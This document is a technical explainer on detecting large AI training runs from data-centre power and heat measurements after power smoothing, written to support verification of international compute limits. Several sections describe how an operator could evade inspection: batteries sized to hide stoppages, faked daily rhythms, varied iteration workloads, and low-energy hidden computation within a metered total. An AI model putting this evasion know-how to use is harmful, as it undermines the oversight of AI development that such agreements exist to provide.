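# Power and heat evidence of AI training after power smoothing

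## What an inspector measures, and why smoothing matters

An AI data centre houses specialised chips, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs), and the power supplies, network and cooling they need. The chips are used mainly for training and inference. Training produces or updates a model, and usually keeps many chips working in sync for days to months. Inference runs a finished model to answer requests. Online inference serves users who are waiting for a reply, while offline inference works through a queue. Training compute is usually measured in FLOP, where one FLOP is one floating-point arithmetic operation.

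Several proposed international agreements would limit large training runs. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals, four of which set outright ceilings, ranging from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP for a single run. Such a ceiling is of little use unless an outside inspector can check what a data centre's operator declares. Electricity is an obvious thing to check, because every computation uses energy and an inspector can put a meter on a cable without trusting the operator's chips, software or staff.

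### Why a training site pulses

A large training job runs on hundreds or thousands of chips at once, sometimes far more. *A Hierarchical Semi-Markov Load Model for AI Data Centers* (2026) explains that every chip must finish its share of the current step before any chip can start the next, because the job has to combine their results in between. Each step, or iteration, therefore has a period of heavy arithmetic, when the chips draw close to their maximum power, and a period of communication, when they mostly wait and draw less. *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads* (2025) puts the heavy period at 55 to 80% of the cycle. Because all the chips wait at the same moment, their dips add up, and the power of the whole site rises and falls about once a second, a rhythm called the iteration cadence.

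The depth of the dips varies considerably. According to *EasyRider* (2026), a paper on damping these swings, large clusters may shed 80 to 95% of their load in fractions of a second. Other models of the same process assume a drop nearer 30%. By contrast, an ordinary cloud data centre runs millions of small unrelated jobs, and its total load drifts over minutes or hours. Inference also lacks a regular rhythm. A serving system adds and removes requests at every step, so the work per step keeps changing and the fluctuations spread over a wide band of frequencies.

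In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) simulated a data centre's power and wrote a program that follows the cadence of the power swings as it changes. When the operator made no attempt to hide the training, the program detected at least 96% of training runs, with false alarms on 1% of inference workloads, using a meter that takes only two readings a second. The program detects a periodic schedule, so other work with a similar cycle would also trigger it. The baseline simulation also assumes that power swings at the chips reach the meter unchanged.

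Power smoothing, which is any use of hardware or software to flatten a data centre's electrical load as it appears from outside, breaks that assumption. *Phase-Coordinated Model Predictive Control for AI Training Power Smoothing* (2026) describes using batteries and supercapacitors, and operators can also insert filler work or adjust the chips themselves. Operators have good reasons for smoothing that are unrelated to inspectors. Grid-disturbance reports have linked AI data centres to oscillations near one cycle per second, and a site's grid-connection agreement may limit how fast and how far its load can swing. *Do Co-Located AI Training Jobs Synchronize?* (2026) discusses this constraint from the operator's side. A flat load is therefore no sign of bad faith, but smoothing may keep the most direct electrical evidence of training from reaching the inspector's meter.

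### Power, energy and heat

Power is the rate at which a site uses energy, in watts. Energy is power added up over time, in joules or megawatt-hours:

E = ∫ P(t) dt

Smoothing changes the shape of P(t) but barely changes its integral. A site that draws a constant 10 MW uses 240 MWh in a day. A site that alternates between 12 MW and 8 MW every half second also uses 240 MWh. A battery can smooth the second site's draw to a constant 10 MW by alternately absorbing and returning 2 MW for half a second at a time. Each half-second transfer is one megajoule, or about 0.28 kWh. The day's total stays the same, apart from a small addition for battery losses.

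Slow changes are harder to smooth than fast ones because they involve more energy. Suppose the 10 MW site stops computing for ten minutes. To keep the outside load flat with storage alone, the storage would have to absorb 10 MW for that whole time, or about 1.7 MWh, which is 6,000 times the energy of the half-second swing.

Chips do no mechanical work and store almost no energy, so nearly all the electricity they use becomes heat, which the cooling system removes. Koopmanschap and Barten therefore treat a facility that draws 10 MW as having a heat load of 10 MW. Heat measurements give an inspector a second record of the same energy, but a blurred one, because metal and water take time to warm up and cool down.

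A site's total power also includes the power used by pumps and fans and the power lost in conversion. Engineers measure this overhead with power usage effectiveness (PUE), the site's total power divided by the power of its computing equipment. At a PUE of 1.2, a site that draws 12 MW uses 10 MW for computing. An inspector who knows only the 12 MW total has to allow for a range of PUE values.

### One question that is really three

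Typically, a site's operator declares inference or other permitted work, and an inspector wants to know whether the site is doing a large training run instead. Kimpson and colleagues set this up as a statistical test between two explanations of the same meter reading. In practice, the answer depends on three separate questions, and evidence that settles one can be useless for another.

For undeclared facilities, an inspector first needs to find out whether a large site exists. The inspector looks for a building that draws tens of megawatts of power and releases it as heat, and does not yet need to know what the machines inside are doing.

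Total energy is the natural measure of how much a site computed, but it converts only roughly into an amount of computation. Energy per operation (the joules spent on each arithmetic operation) depends on the chip, the number format, the data and the clock speed, and the operator controls most of these. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) addresses this question but not the type of workload. It expresses the uncertainty as a hidden-compute bound (β), which is the most undeclared computation that an energy reading cannot rule out, as a fraction of what the machine could do in its declared number format.

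Electrical measurements can distinguish training from inference only by the pattern of power use over time, and smoothing alters that pattern. Total energy use doesn't distinguish them, because both consist of multiplications and additions and a joule is the same whichever one uses it.

Evidence also differs in what conclusions it can support. Some measurements might support a finding that training took place. Others can only rule something out. For example, if a site used too little energy for a run above the limit, even on assumptions generous to a cheat, it did not carry out such a run on metered power. Weaker evidence may only justify a closer look, such as a visit or a request for records.

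### Where to measure, and who has to agree

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) sorts ways of checking an agreement by the cooperation they need. The cooperation an inspector needs to measure power or heat also depends on where they measure it.

| Place | What the inspector gets | Cooperation needed |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite | Surface heat and visible cooling equipment | None |
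| Grid connection | Power entering the site, from utility or grid-operator records | The utility's, unless an intelligence service obtains the data |
| Site meter | Total power, including cooling and losses | The operator's, plus checks for unmetered cables and generators |
| Rack, server or chip | Power of the computing equipment itself | The operator's, for many devices inside the halls |
| Cooling system | Heat carried away by water or air | The operator's, for sensors on pipes or ducts |

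A battery smooths power swings only on its grid side, so a sensor between the battery and the chips still records them. If the operator smooths the load on the chips themselves, moving the meter closer to the chips does not reveal the swings.

Wasil and colleagues propose energy monitoring both for finding unauthorised data centres and for checking known ones. An inspector would estimate the energy reaching a site, convert it into an approximate number of FLOP, and compare consumption with what the operator reported. As a precedent, they cite economists who have used electricity consumption to question China's published growth figures. This suggests that energy data can reveal gross discrepancies, but it is little evidence that the data can distinguish one computation from another. They call the method "unproven in practice" and expect coarse measurements to catch only large violations.

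In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) also see finding sites as the main use of power grid analysis. By their figures, 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips draw about 130 MW, and only around 500 data centres in the world have a capacity above 10 MW. A 130 MW load is hard to overlook on a grid, though they note that a state could supply one covertly, since the largest naval reactors produce electricity on that scale. For declared sites, they suggest power accounting, in which the inspector calculates the power the listed chips should draw and checks the meter for an excess that would suggest undeclared chips. Mixed hardware generations make the expected draw uncertain.

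Scher and Thiergart judge that a state could probably disguise training as inference in measurements such as power draw, and that a slowdown of around 20% would be tolerable. They propose giving inspectors temporary access to the code. An inspector would record the power draw while confirming that the site was running permitted work, then watch for departures from that baseline. This method does not depend on once-a-second swings in particular, but inspectors would have less of a pattern to compare if a battery smoothed the power draw.

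*Detection of Synchronized AI Data Center Load Episodes Using SCADA Telemetry* (2026) uses data that grid operators already collect through SCADA, the control system they use to monitor substations. When one training job spans several campuses, they run each iteration in sync, so the loads at separate substations rise and fall together. This pattern would help an inspector who suspects that a run is split between sites, provided the data center operator has not smoothed the loads.

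*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed plan for measuring inside a site. It proposes sensors that are physically separate from the chips and secured against tampering. These would support "compute accounting", in which the inspector estimates how much computing a site did and checks that declared work explains nearly all of it. A few standard electricity meters could cover a whole data centre. Metering each chip would give smaller errors but could mean redesigning servers to fit thousands of sensors, and one sensor per rack is a compromise. No simple rule converts power into computation at any of these levels, because chips run at anything from below 1% to around 90% of their theoretical speed, depending on the task and how well it is tuned. Baker and colleagues therefore pair the sensors with other checks, such as re-running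 samples of the declared work, and use coarse classification of workloads by power draw only as a supplement.

Koopmanschap and Barten are the most explicit about the limits of monitoring power from outside. The pattern to look for in utility records is a high load that varies little over the day, but many other customers have the same pattern. Aluminium smelters, chip factories, paper mills and chemical plants run around the clock, and so do cryptocurrency mines, of which the US government has identified 137 with a combined capacity of 10,275 MW. A 10 MW data centre, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s, is visible to the utility but hard to distinguish from these customers. A 1 MW data centre resembles a large hospital or a cold store. If an operator generates its power on site, the load doesn't appear in the utility's records. Koopmanschap and Barten still see value in combining power records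 with satellite images, because a building that looks ordinary from above may have an unusual electricity bill.

### What remains after smoothing

Residual evidence is what a measurement still shows about the workload once smoothing has removed the fast swings, and it comes in four kinds.

An inspector can use integrated energy, the total over days or months, to set an upper bound on how much the chips computed, if the inspector can also establish a lower bound on the energy per operation.

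A steady high load, with a load factor (average power divided by maximum power) close to one and little daily variation, is more consistent with a long training run than with a service that people use less at night. It is also consistent with offline inference or a smelter.

An inspector can check the electricity meter against the heat in the cooling system. If that heat is detectable from above, the inspector can also use it to find a site that has no meter.

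A fault can halt a whole training job for minutes while the operator restarts it from a checkpoint, a saved copy of the run's state. A battery sized for one-second swings cannot cover a stoppage that long.

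## Meta's 83,000-chip cluster: what smoothing removes and what it leaves

Meta runs a 150 MW data centre with about 83,000 of Nvidia's GB200 chips, each of which can draw up to 1,200 W. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (Ardestani, Piga and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta planned the site's power supply and how it manages the load. The site has five buildings of around 30 MW each and is part of a 1 GW cluster. It can run training or inference, but Meta planned the power supply around pre-training, the long first stage of training a model, because that stage makes the heaviest demands. The paper also reports that a small piece of software removed the pulses of training from the cluster's power trace.

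### Why the power swings

Engineers try to overlap communication with computation, so the chips exchange one set of results while they calculate the next. Some communication can't overlap, and it causes the dips in power. Chips account for more than 70% of a rack's power at Meta's site, so the rack has little other load to dilute the dips.

*Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* (Choukse, Warrier and colleagues, 2025), a joint paper by Microsoft, OpenAI and Nvidia, shows the same pattern in measurements from a large training job on H100 racks. Most of the variation in the job's power was at frequencies between 0.2 and 3 cycles per second, although some jobs pause only once every few tens of seconds. A 30% drop in power, towards the low end of the published range, would reduce a 150 MW site's draw by 45 MW.

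Power swings at these frequencies can do physical damage. Below one cycle per second, they can make distant parts of a grid oscillate against each other, and above about seven, they can twist turbine shafts. Choukse and colleagues cite a January 2019 incident in which a faulty power station in Florida drove an oscillation with a source of about 200 MW, and they expect the synchronised part of a large training load to exceed that. A utility that limits how fast a site's load can change may therefore also limit how much of the variation falls within a critical band, such as 0.1 to 20 Hz. Operators design their smoothing to meet such limits, which don't cover changes that take ten minutes or a day.

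### Filling the gaps with extra arithmetic

Meta's engineers considered a filler load that would switch on only when the power was about to drop. Tying it to communication events would have required substantial changes to PyTorch, the framework the training code runs on, and the site's power sensors were too slow to trigger it. They instead chose a program that runs all the time. It continuously sends instructions to the chip's Tensor Cores, the units that multiply matrices, and works only on numbers in the chip's registers so that it doesn't compete with training for memory. It also times its own instructions. A slowdown means the training job needs that part of the chip, so the filler stops running there.

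The filler can draw nearly 800 W per chip and slows the training job by less than 3%. Users turn it on with a single setting. Ardestani and colleagues show a power trace from the whole training cluster in which the pulses vanish once the filler is running, and they describe them as completely mitigated.

Whether the removal looks complete depends on the meter. Meta limits each chip to 1,020 W in normal operation, so a filler that reaches 800 W could leave a step of up to 220 W per chip, or about 18 MW across the site. The real step may be much smaller, since a chip doesn't always compute at its limit. Ardestani and colleagues give no figure for it, and the site's standard rack sensors couldn't measure it, because they average over one second and log a reading only every few seconds.

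The filler also uses a lot of electricity. If the chips would otherwise fall to 200 W for 30% of each cycle and the filler holds them at 800 W, it adds 600 W for 30% of the time, or 180 W per chip on average. Across 83,000 chips, that is about 15 MW, a tenth of the site's supply. An inspector who estimates an upper limit on training from the site's total energy would still get a valid limit, but a looser one, because some of the energy went to filler computation that did no training.

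Subtracting the filler power that an operator reports from the total would be risky, because some of that filler could be real work, which looks the same on an electricity meter. Choukse and colleagues considered using a useful low-priority job as the filler, and preferred artificial work mainly because saving and restoring a real job's state takes time. Filling the gaps with real work is therefore inconvenient but possible.

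Other companies have built similar tools. Choukse and colleagues' Firefly checks the chip's activity every millisecond and adds matrix multiplications when activity falls. It can raise a chip to its full rated power and slows training by less than 5%, but it occupies many ordinary processor cores. Oracle's *A Tiny GPU Heartbeat for Smoothing AI Power Spikes* describes a filler that detects whether the chip is busy within about five milliseconds by repeatedly sending it a tiny task and timing the response. Nvidia has built some smoothing into the GB200, with adjustable limits on how fast power can rise or fall, a minimum power level, and timers that delay the drop when work stops. An inspector should expect some form of smoothing at any large training site.

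### Smoothing with batteries

An operator can also smooth the power before it reaches the chips, without changing how the chips run. *EasyRider* describes a power supply for a single rack that combines a passive filter of coils and capacitors with a battery. The passive filter removes variations faster than about four cycles per second. A control circuit handles slower ones by sensing each change in the rack's current and making the battery supply or absorb the difference. On the grid side, power never changes by more than 10% of the rack's rating per second, and a full transition from high to low takes about 30 seconds.

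Jensen, Wilkins and colleagues (2026), in *Active Filter Design for Buffering Datacenter-Scale Power Fluctuations from Training AI*, give the mathematics of the same 10 kW prototype, so the two papers amount to one experiment. In a 40 MW cluster's power trace they found drops as steep as 193.7 MW per second, whereas a good gas turbine can change its output by perhaps 0.5 MW per second. Their circuit behaves like a low-pass filter, which lets slow variations through and weakens fast ones. A variation at frequency f keeps at most this share of its size:

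share = 1 / √(1 + (f/f₀)²)

The filter's cutoff frequency f₀ is about 0.016 Hz, or one cycle per minute. The filter leaves 1.6% of a power swing that repeats every second. The training trace that *EasyRider* uses as a test also has deep dips about every 22 seconds, and a third of that swing gets through. A swing that repeats every ten minutes would pass almost unchanged.

The prototype's parts cost about $3,500. At that price per watt, equipping a GB200 rack would add less than 1.25% to its cost. In a test with an old two-chip server, the battery system used 19% less energy than a software filler. *EasyRider* attributes much of the gap to the filler's warm-up period, which would matter far less in a run of several weeks.

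### How much storage hides an event

Consider a load that stays high for a share D of each period T and is lower by ΔP for the rest. Its average lies D × ΔP above the low level. In the high phase the site needs (1 − D) × ΔP more than the average, for a time D × T. A store that keeps the grid supply constant at the average has to provide that difference, and it recovers the same amount in the low phase. It must therefore hold at least

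E = D(1 − D) ΔP T

For a 45 MW swing once a second with D = 0.7, this gives 0.21 × 45 MW × 1 s, which is 9.45 megajoules (about 2.6 kWh). The result isn't very sensitive to D, since D(1 − D) is never more than 0.25.

If 100 MW of load disappears for ten minutes, the store has to absorb about 17 MWh. A day–night cycle is closer to a sine wave, and the energy above the average in half a cycle is ΔP × T/(2π), where ΔP is the difference between peak and trough and T is 24 hours. A 30 MW difference therefore needs about 115 MWh of storage.

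| Event | Least storage that hides it | What passes the active filter |
|---|---|---|
| 45 MW swing every second | 2.6 kWh | 1.6% |
| 45 MW swing every 22 seconds | 58 kWh | About a third |
| 100 MW stop for ten minutes | 17 MWh | Nearly the full drop, after about 30 seconds |
| 30 MW day–night swing | 115 MWh | All of it |

Jensen and colleagues size their own battery in a similar way. After a lasting change in load, the filter's battery has to supply or absorb energy equal to the size of the change divided by 2πf₀, which for their cutoff means multiplying it by ten seconds. A 100 MW drop would use about 280 kWh of capacity. That is enough to make a sudden drop gradual, but hiding the same drop for ten minutes takes 60 times as much.

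These figures are minimum energies. A real battery may hold far more, because for one-second swings it must be large enough to charge and discharge at the required speed. The *EasyRider* prototype uses less than 1% of its battery's capacity, which is about 7.4 kWh, enough to run the 10 kW rack for 44 minutes. The designers oversized the battery deliberately, but at the same ratio a 150 MW site would have about 110 MWh, which is more than enough for a ten-minute stop and close to what the day–night rhythm requires.

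On such a site, slow changes would reach the grid because the control circuit lets them through, and the operator could change that. An inspector who finds batteries should therefore ask how much energy they hold, because batteries installed for one-second swings may also be able to cover longer ones. Capacitors are less of a concern because, according to *EasyRider*, the ones in Nvidia's newer GB300 racks cover events of up to 60 milliseconds.

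A determined operator could probably afford the storage. The prototype's parts, including electronics, cost about $470 per kWh of battery, so 115 MWh would cost roughly $54 million. *EasyRider* puts the price of a GB200 rack at $3.7 million, so 83,000 chips, at 72 per rack, would cost more than $4 billion.

Filler work can also hide slow events, but the operator has to pay for the electricity. Filling a 100 MW gap for ten minutes takes 17 MWh, or about $1,700 at ten cents per kWh. Filling in a 30 MW day–night swing to keep power at its peak takes 360 MWh a day, or $36,000. To hide a stoppage, the filler would have to keep running after the training job failed. Ardestani and colleagues don't discuss whether Meta's filler does this. If it does, a failed job at Meta's site might show up as a modest step in power instead of a deep drop.

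An operator who declares inference but secretly trains may instead want to add a daily rhythm to a flat training load. Storage can do this too, and adding a 30 MW rhythm takes the same 115 MWh as removing one.

Evidence from slow changes in power thus survives ordinary smoothing. Removing it is physically possible, but costs more and is seldom required by the grid. *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026), a review of the field, describes training at hourly resolution as a large and relatively steady industrial load that varies mainly over seconds or less. Smoothing these fast variations hardly changes an hourly record. Choukse and colleagues do mention one incentive to hide longer events: utilities compare planned with actual consumption over intervals of 5 to 15 minutes, and may penalise large deviations.

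Storage also only shifts energy in time. A battery that absorbs 17 MWh during a stoppage has to release it later, for example by reducing the site's grid draw by 0.7 MW over the following day. Over weeks, the only energy the grid meter does not record is the charge the battery held when the measurement began, and even 110 MWh would run a 150 MW site for less than an hour. Filler work only adds to the total. Neither method lets a site do more computing than its energy supply permits, so an upper bound based on total energy use still holds after smoothing.

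If a battery hid a ten-minute stop from the electricity meter, the heat entering the cooling system would still fall.

### How much smoothing the cadence survives

Smoothing may leave some of the cadence, and the simulation by Kimpson and colleagues gives some idea of how much an inspector needs. Their program divides a five-minute power record into overlapping 16-second pieces. In each piece, it measures how strongly the power varies at each frequency between 0.3 and 1.7 Hz. It then looks for a strong frequency that shifts only slowly from one piece to the next.

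The tracking program has to allow for changes in cadence because an overheating chip or a congested network link can slow every iteration, sometimes for hours. A simpler test for a fixed frequency detected 98% of simulated runs when the cadence was steady, but only 59% when it varied by 0.1 Hz. The tracking program detected every run when the cadence varied by 0.4 Hz or less, and 96% when it varied by 1.5 Hz, the largest variation tested.

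A modest meter is enough if it takes at least two readings a second and averages each one over no more than half a second. Detection fell to 33% with one reading a second, and to 32% when each reading was averaged over a full second, even with 20 readings a second. An average over one whole cycle is the same wherever the cycle starts, so averaging over a second removes a one-second rhythm. Meta's rack sensors average over one second, as would many ordinary power logs, so an inspector who wants to measure the rhythm will usually have to install a meter for the purpose.

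To test partial suppression, Kimpson and colleagues weakened a band of frequencies on the way to the meter. Removing 50% of the swing at the centre of the band reduced detection by at most two percentage points. Removing 90 to 100% at 1.0 to 1.2 Hz, in the middle of the usual range, reduced detection to between 45 and 63%. An operator therefore has to remove nearly all of the swing to make a serious difference. Even then, the simulated program still flagged about half of the five-minute records, and a real run would supply thousands of them, although records from the same run tend to be flagged or missed together.

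A battery like Jensen and colleagues' would leave only 1.6% of a one-second swing, but it would also weaken the other rapid variations in the computing load. The program compares each frequency with its neighbours, so weakening them all should hurt detection less than removing the cadence alone. If the remaining signal were weak enough, the meter's noise, or the power drawn by pumps and fans that don't run through the battery, would hide it. Kimpson and colleagues measured how filters of this general type weaken the signal, but they tested detection only with the narrower kind, so nobody has shown whether the cadence would still be detectable.

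They also simulated an operator who raises the power during the gaps, as Meta's filler does. The program detected every such run at every strength they tried. But the simulated site also ran several small training and fine-tuning jobs without filler, and their rhythms may have become easier to detect once filler smoothed the main job's power. The result may therefore not apply to a site where every job uses filler.

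Other disguises change the training schedule. The most effective one varied the amount of work in each iteration and hid up to 73% of five-minute records from detection. A full day of observation was still enough to detect 87% of these runs, with false alarms for 0.1% of sites that were not training AI. In small-scale experiments, training this way took 93% more computation to reach the same result.

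The program can also flag work other than training. Kimpson and colleagues point out that offline inference can repeat the same steps in a regular cycle, and so can servers that only process incoming prompts. The Uptime Institute's *Handling AI power fluctuations at the root cause* (2026) states that inference does not produce electrical patterns similar to those of training, which is a fair description of online inference but not of these workloads. Kimpson and colleagues also tested three more elaborate classifiers on simulated loads that only resembled training, including inference requests arriving at regular intervals and the oscillation of a power controller. Each classifier labelled at least 97% of them as training. A regular cycle in the meter data is a strong reason to look more closely, but an inspector would need other evidence to support a finding.

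All of these detection rates come from synthetic data. The training half of the model uses published measurements of chips and data centres. Kimpson and colleagues built the inference half from how serving systems schedule requests, and have not compared it with real power records. They also measured a single A100, an older Nvidia chip, where the cadence was only about 0.4% of the chip's power. A chip working alone never has to wait for others, so this result is weak evidence about a large cluster. No one has yet run the test that matters, which is to measure a real multi-chip training job with an outside meter.

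Kimpson and colleagues concede that a large enough energy store would erase the signal, but they did not model one. Such a store would not slow computing, but the operator would have to buy the equipment, accept its wear and lose some energy. Wear may not deter operators much. *EasyRider* uses an ageing model to estimate that its battery would last about ten years under deep and frequent swings, and around 60 under milder ones. However, Oracle expects the smoothing hardware in some of Nvidia's newer racks to last only one to two years.

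A second meter between the store and the chips would still record the cadence. A meter on the store would also record it, because a battery that cancels the cadence has to charge and discharge in time with it. If the batteries sit inside the racks, as in *EasyRider*, the inspector needs access to the racks.

Measuring current at the chip gives a much more detailed signal than a site meter. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a current probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 and recorded it ten million times a second. From five-second recordings, their classifier distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, largely by recognising when the chip updates the model, a short and relatively quiet phase that inference lacks. Disguising training as inference reduced training speed by 28 to 69%.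 Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, used a similar probe to check whether an H200 was doing only the work its operator had declared. The method learns what permitted work looks like and flags anything else. It flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second windows that contained training, and caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among inference, typically within three seconds. But when about a minute and a half of training contaminated 28 minutes of reference recordings, it missed one form of hidden training entirely, and raised no false alarms on permitted work that might have revealed the problem. Both studies used a single chip, and neither tested one running a filler like Meta's. A site meter can't recover this detail, but one meter can cover a whole building. Measuring at the chip would require a probe on each of the 83,000 chips at Meta's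 site, or on a sample of them that the operator couldn't predict.

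## The A100 experiment: how far measured energy limits hidden computation

Without a probe on every chip, an inspector must rely on ordinary electricity meters, which mostly give a total. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson and colleagues work out how much undeclared computation could be hidden in such a total. They assume the operator declares an amount of work and the inspector reads a meter that the operator can't tamper with. The operator controls everything else, including the data, the number format and the clock speed.

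They estimate the hidden-compute bound (β) from measurements of Nvidia's A100 chip. If the inspector has only the meter and confirmation of the declared number format, β is 1.16 in the worst case, meaning the reading cannot rule out hidden work equal to 116% of the chip's full capacity in that format. Further checks and assumptions lower β to 0.059, but inspectors cannot yet carry out one of the checks.

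### What an operation costs

A chip's power has one part that depends on how much it computes and one part that doesn't:

P = rF + P₀

F is the number of operations per second and r is the energy per operation. P₀ is the overhead power the chip draws even when it computes nothing, for example through transistor leakage. An operation is one multiplication or addition in any number format, so F includes integer operations, unlike a FLOP count.

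The formula follows from how transistors use energy. Circuits use energy when they switch, and their switching power is αCV²f. C is the capacitance of the circuits (the charge they take up per volt), V is the voltage, f is the clock speed, and α is the share of the capacitance that switches in each clock cycle. A chip that completes N operations per cycle does F = Nf operations per second, so each operation costs

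r = α (C/N) V²

A faster clock raises the energy used per operation only because a chip needs a higher voltage to run faster, and the energy per operation rises with the square of the voltage.

The operator therefore has four ways to change r: the number format, the data, where the chip keeps the data, and the voltage. To measure the first three, Kimpson and colleagues had an A100 multiply matrices in 60 ways, combining five number formats, six kinds of data and two memory arrangements. Multiplying two n × n matrices takes 2n³ operations, so they knew exactly how much computation the chip did. They read the energy from the chip's own counter.

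Number format made the most difference, a factor of 13.5. Multiplying 32-bit numbers uses much more circuitry than multiplying 8-bit integers, and the 16-bit formats common in training fall in between.

Changing the data changed the energy used by a factor of 1.88. A chip switches far more transistors when it multiplies random numbers than when it multiplies zeros. *Input-Dependent Power Usage in GPUs* (Gregersen, Patel and Choukse, 2024) reports the same effect. Changing only the contents of the matrices, and not their size, changed the A100's power by up to 38%, although each multiplication took the same time. The trends were similar on an older V100 and a newer H100. Gregersen and colleagues suspect that the cause is the number of bits that flip between 0 and 1, as *Understanding the Impact of Input Entropy on FPU, CPU, and GPU Power* (2022) had proposed. They also found that 16-bit multiplication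 on the chip's Tensor Cores draws more power than the other formats they tried, including 32-bit. This is compatible with 16-bit multiplication using less energy per operation, because the chip does far more 16-bit operations each second.

Memory locality, meaning whether the chip finds its data in a nearby cache or must fetch it from main memory, changed energy use by only 4%. That figure probably doesn't apply to all work. Multiplying large matrices reuses each number many times, so it needs few fetches per operation. *EnergAIzer* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2026), which presents a method for predicting chip power, compared two matrix multiplications that took similar times but used the cache differently. One drew 197 W and the other 236 W, 20% more.

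Kimpson and colleagues could not measure the effect of voltage because their computing cluster didn't let them set the clock speed. They assume the voltage can vary by about 10% either way, which gives a factor of (1.1/0.9)², or roughly 1.5. In their main measurements, the clock stayed between 1,335 and 1,410 MHz, but the A100 can run as slowly as 210 MHz. Afzal, Li and Panzlaff (2026) tested the whole range in *Modeling and Chasing the Energy-Efficiency Sweet Spots in Modern GPUs* and found that power rises linearly with clock speed up to a transition point and more steeply above it. For molecular simulations on the A100, the most efficient setting was around 990 MHz. The β experiment therefore sampled only the fast end of the range, where each operation tends to use more energy.

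Across the 60 combinations, the energy required ranged from 0.786 picojoules (pJ, trillionths of a joule) for 8-bit zeros to 19.5 pJ for 32-bit data that flipped as many bits as possible. If an inspector can confirm that the declared work used 16-bit numbers, the range narrows to between 1.10 and 2.19 pJ.

### Why one total fits many workloads

Suppose a meter records 1,000 joules on top of the chip's overhead. That is enough energy for 457 trillion operations at 2.19 pJ each, 909 trillion at 1.10 pJ, or almost 2,000 trillion at 0.51 pJ, the lowest energy per operation the experiment found for hidden work. A more accurate meter wouldn't narrow this range, because the uncertainty is in the conversion from joules to operations.

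The reading fits a range of possible totals. The bottom of the range is the declared work, if the inspector has other reasons to believe the operator did it. The top is the declared work plus the most hidden work that would still fit the reading. β is the width of this range as a fraction of the chip's capacity.

### Two limits on hidden work

Let C_dec be the number of declared operations and C_hid the number of hidden ones. The chip uses

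E = r_dec C_dec + r_hid C_hid + E₀

where E₀ is the overhead energy. An honest operator could have used as much as r_hi C_dec + E₀,hi, which is the declared work at its highest possible cost plus the highest possible overhead. A reading above that level would support a finding that the operator did undeclared work, provided the inspector has the right upper values. A reading below it doesn't clear the operator.

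A cheat gets the most room by doing the declared work at its lowest cost, keeping the overhead low and choosing the cheapest hidden operations. The energy this frees up limits the hidden work to

C_hid ≤ [(r_hi − r_lo) C_dec + ΔE₀] / r_hid

where ΔE₀ is the gap between the highest and lowest overhead energy. Now let h be the declared use, the share of the chip's peak capacity that the declared work takes up. Dividing by the peak capacity gives the first limit, the energy budget:

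h (r_hi − r_lo)/r_hid + ΔP₀/(r_hid F_max)

Here ΔP₀ is the gap between the highest and lowest overhead power, and F_max is the peak speed in the declared format. The budget grows with h because uncertainty about the energy used per declared operation matters more when there are more operations.

Chip time also limits hidden work. The declared work takes at least a share h of the time, which leaves at most 1 − h for hidden work. If the hidden format runs γ times as fast as the declared one, this second limit is (1 − h)γ, which reaches zero when the declared work takes all the time.

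β is the smaller of the two limits. The operator chooses h, so the inspector has to quote the worst case, β*, which lies where the rising limit meets the falling one. If s stands for (r_hi − r_lo)/r_hid and b for ΔP₀/(r_hid F_max), then

β* = γ(s + b)/(s + γ)

### Putting in the numbers

The range of 1.10 to 2.19 pJ for declared work comes from the matrix measurements. Kimpson and colleagues ran two more experiments to find the overhead and the least energy that hidden work could use.

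They estimated the overhead by measuring the chip's power in five idle states, five times each. It drew as little as 62.9 W before any program had started using it and as much as 96.2 W immediately after heavy work. They widened the range by 5% at each end to allow for sensor error, which gives 59.8 to 101.0 W, a band of 41.2 W.

Dividing total energy by total operations would overstate the energy used by hidden work, because the chip draws its baseline power whether or not it does anything extra. Kimpson and colleagues therefore measured how much the energy rose as they added increasing amounts of hidden work to 10-second windows in which declared 16-bit work kept the chip busy for 30% of the time. Each hidden 8-bit operation added 0.53 pJ and each 16-bit operation 0.77 pJ. For the bound, they use the lower ends of the confidence intervals, 0.51 and 0.76 pJ, because lower energy per operation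 favours a cheat. The hidden operations all multiplied zeros, so they used as little energy as possible but did no useful work.

Nvidia's published peak speeds for the A100 are 312 trillion operations per second for 16-bit numbers and 624 trillion for 8-bit integers, so γ is 2. The worst case comes at 42% declared use, where the declared work is about 131 trillion operations per second. Over one second, doing these operations at 1.10 pJ each instead of 2.19 pJ saves 143 joules, and the overhead band allows another 41. These 184 joules are enough for 361 trillion hidden operations at 0.51 pJ each, or 1.16 times the 312 trillion the chip could do in its declared format. The chip is also free for 58% of the second, which is enough time for 361 trillion operations at 624 trillion per second.

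Above 42% declared use, the energy reading doesn't further limit hidden work, because that work could fill all the spare time without pushing total energy too high. The reading is more useful on a lightly used chip. At 10% declared use, it limits hidden work to 0.47 of a machine, while spare capacity alone would allow 1.8.

The figure of 1.16 depends on speeds that chips rarely reach. In the experiment, the A100 performed 247 trillion 16-bit operations per second and 308 trillion 8-bit ones, speeds that would give a β* of 0.91. If the inspector can assume that the hidden work also used 16-bit numbers, β* is 0.66.

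### Two runs with the same energy

β* is an upper limit, and a real operator may not be able to reach it. The formula gives the cheat the cheapest declared work, the lowest overhead and the cheapest hidden work all at once. A chip that has been working hard will not have the overhead of a cold one, for example.

To find out how much computation could be hidden in a real schedule, Kimpson and colleagues compared pairs of 10-second runs on another A100. The honest run did a fixed amount of declared work on data that took a lot of energy to process, and then idled. The cheating run did the same number of declared operations on data that took less energy, and used the energy saved for hidden 8-bit work. It passed if its total energy was no more than three standard deviations above the average for honest runs.

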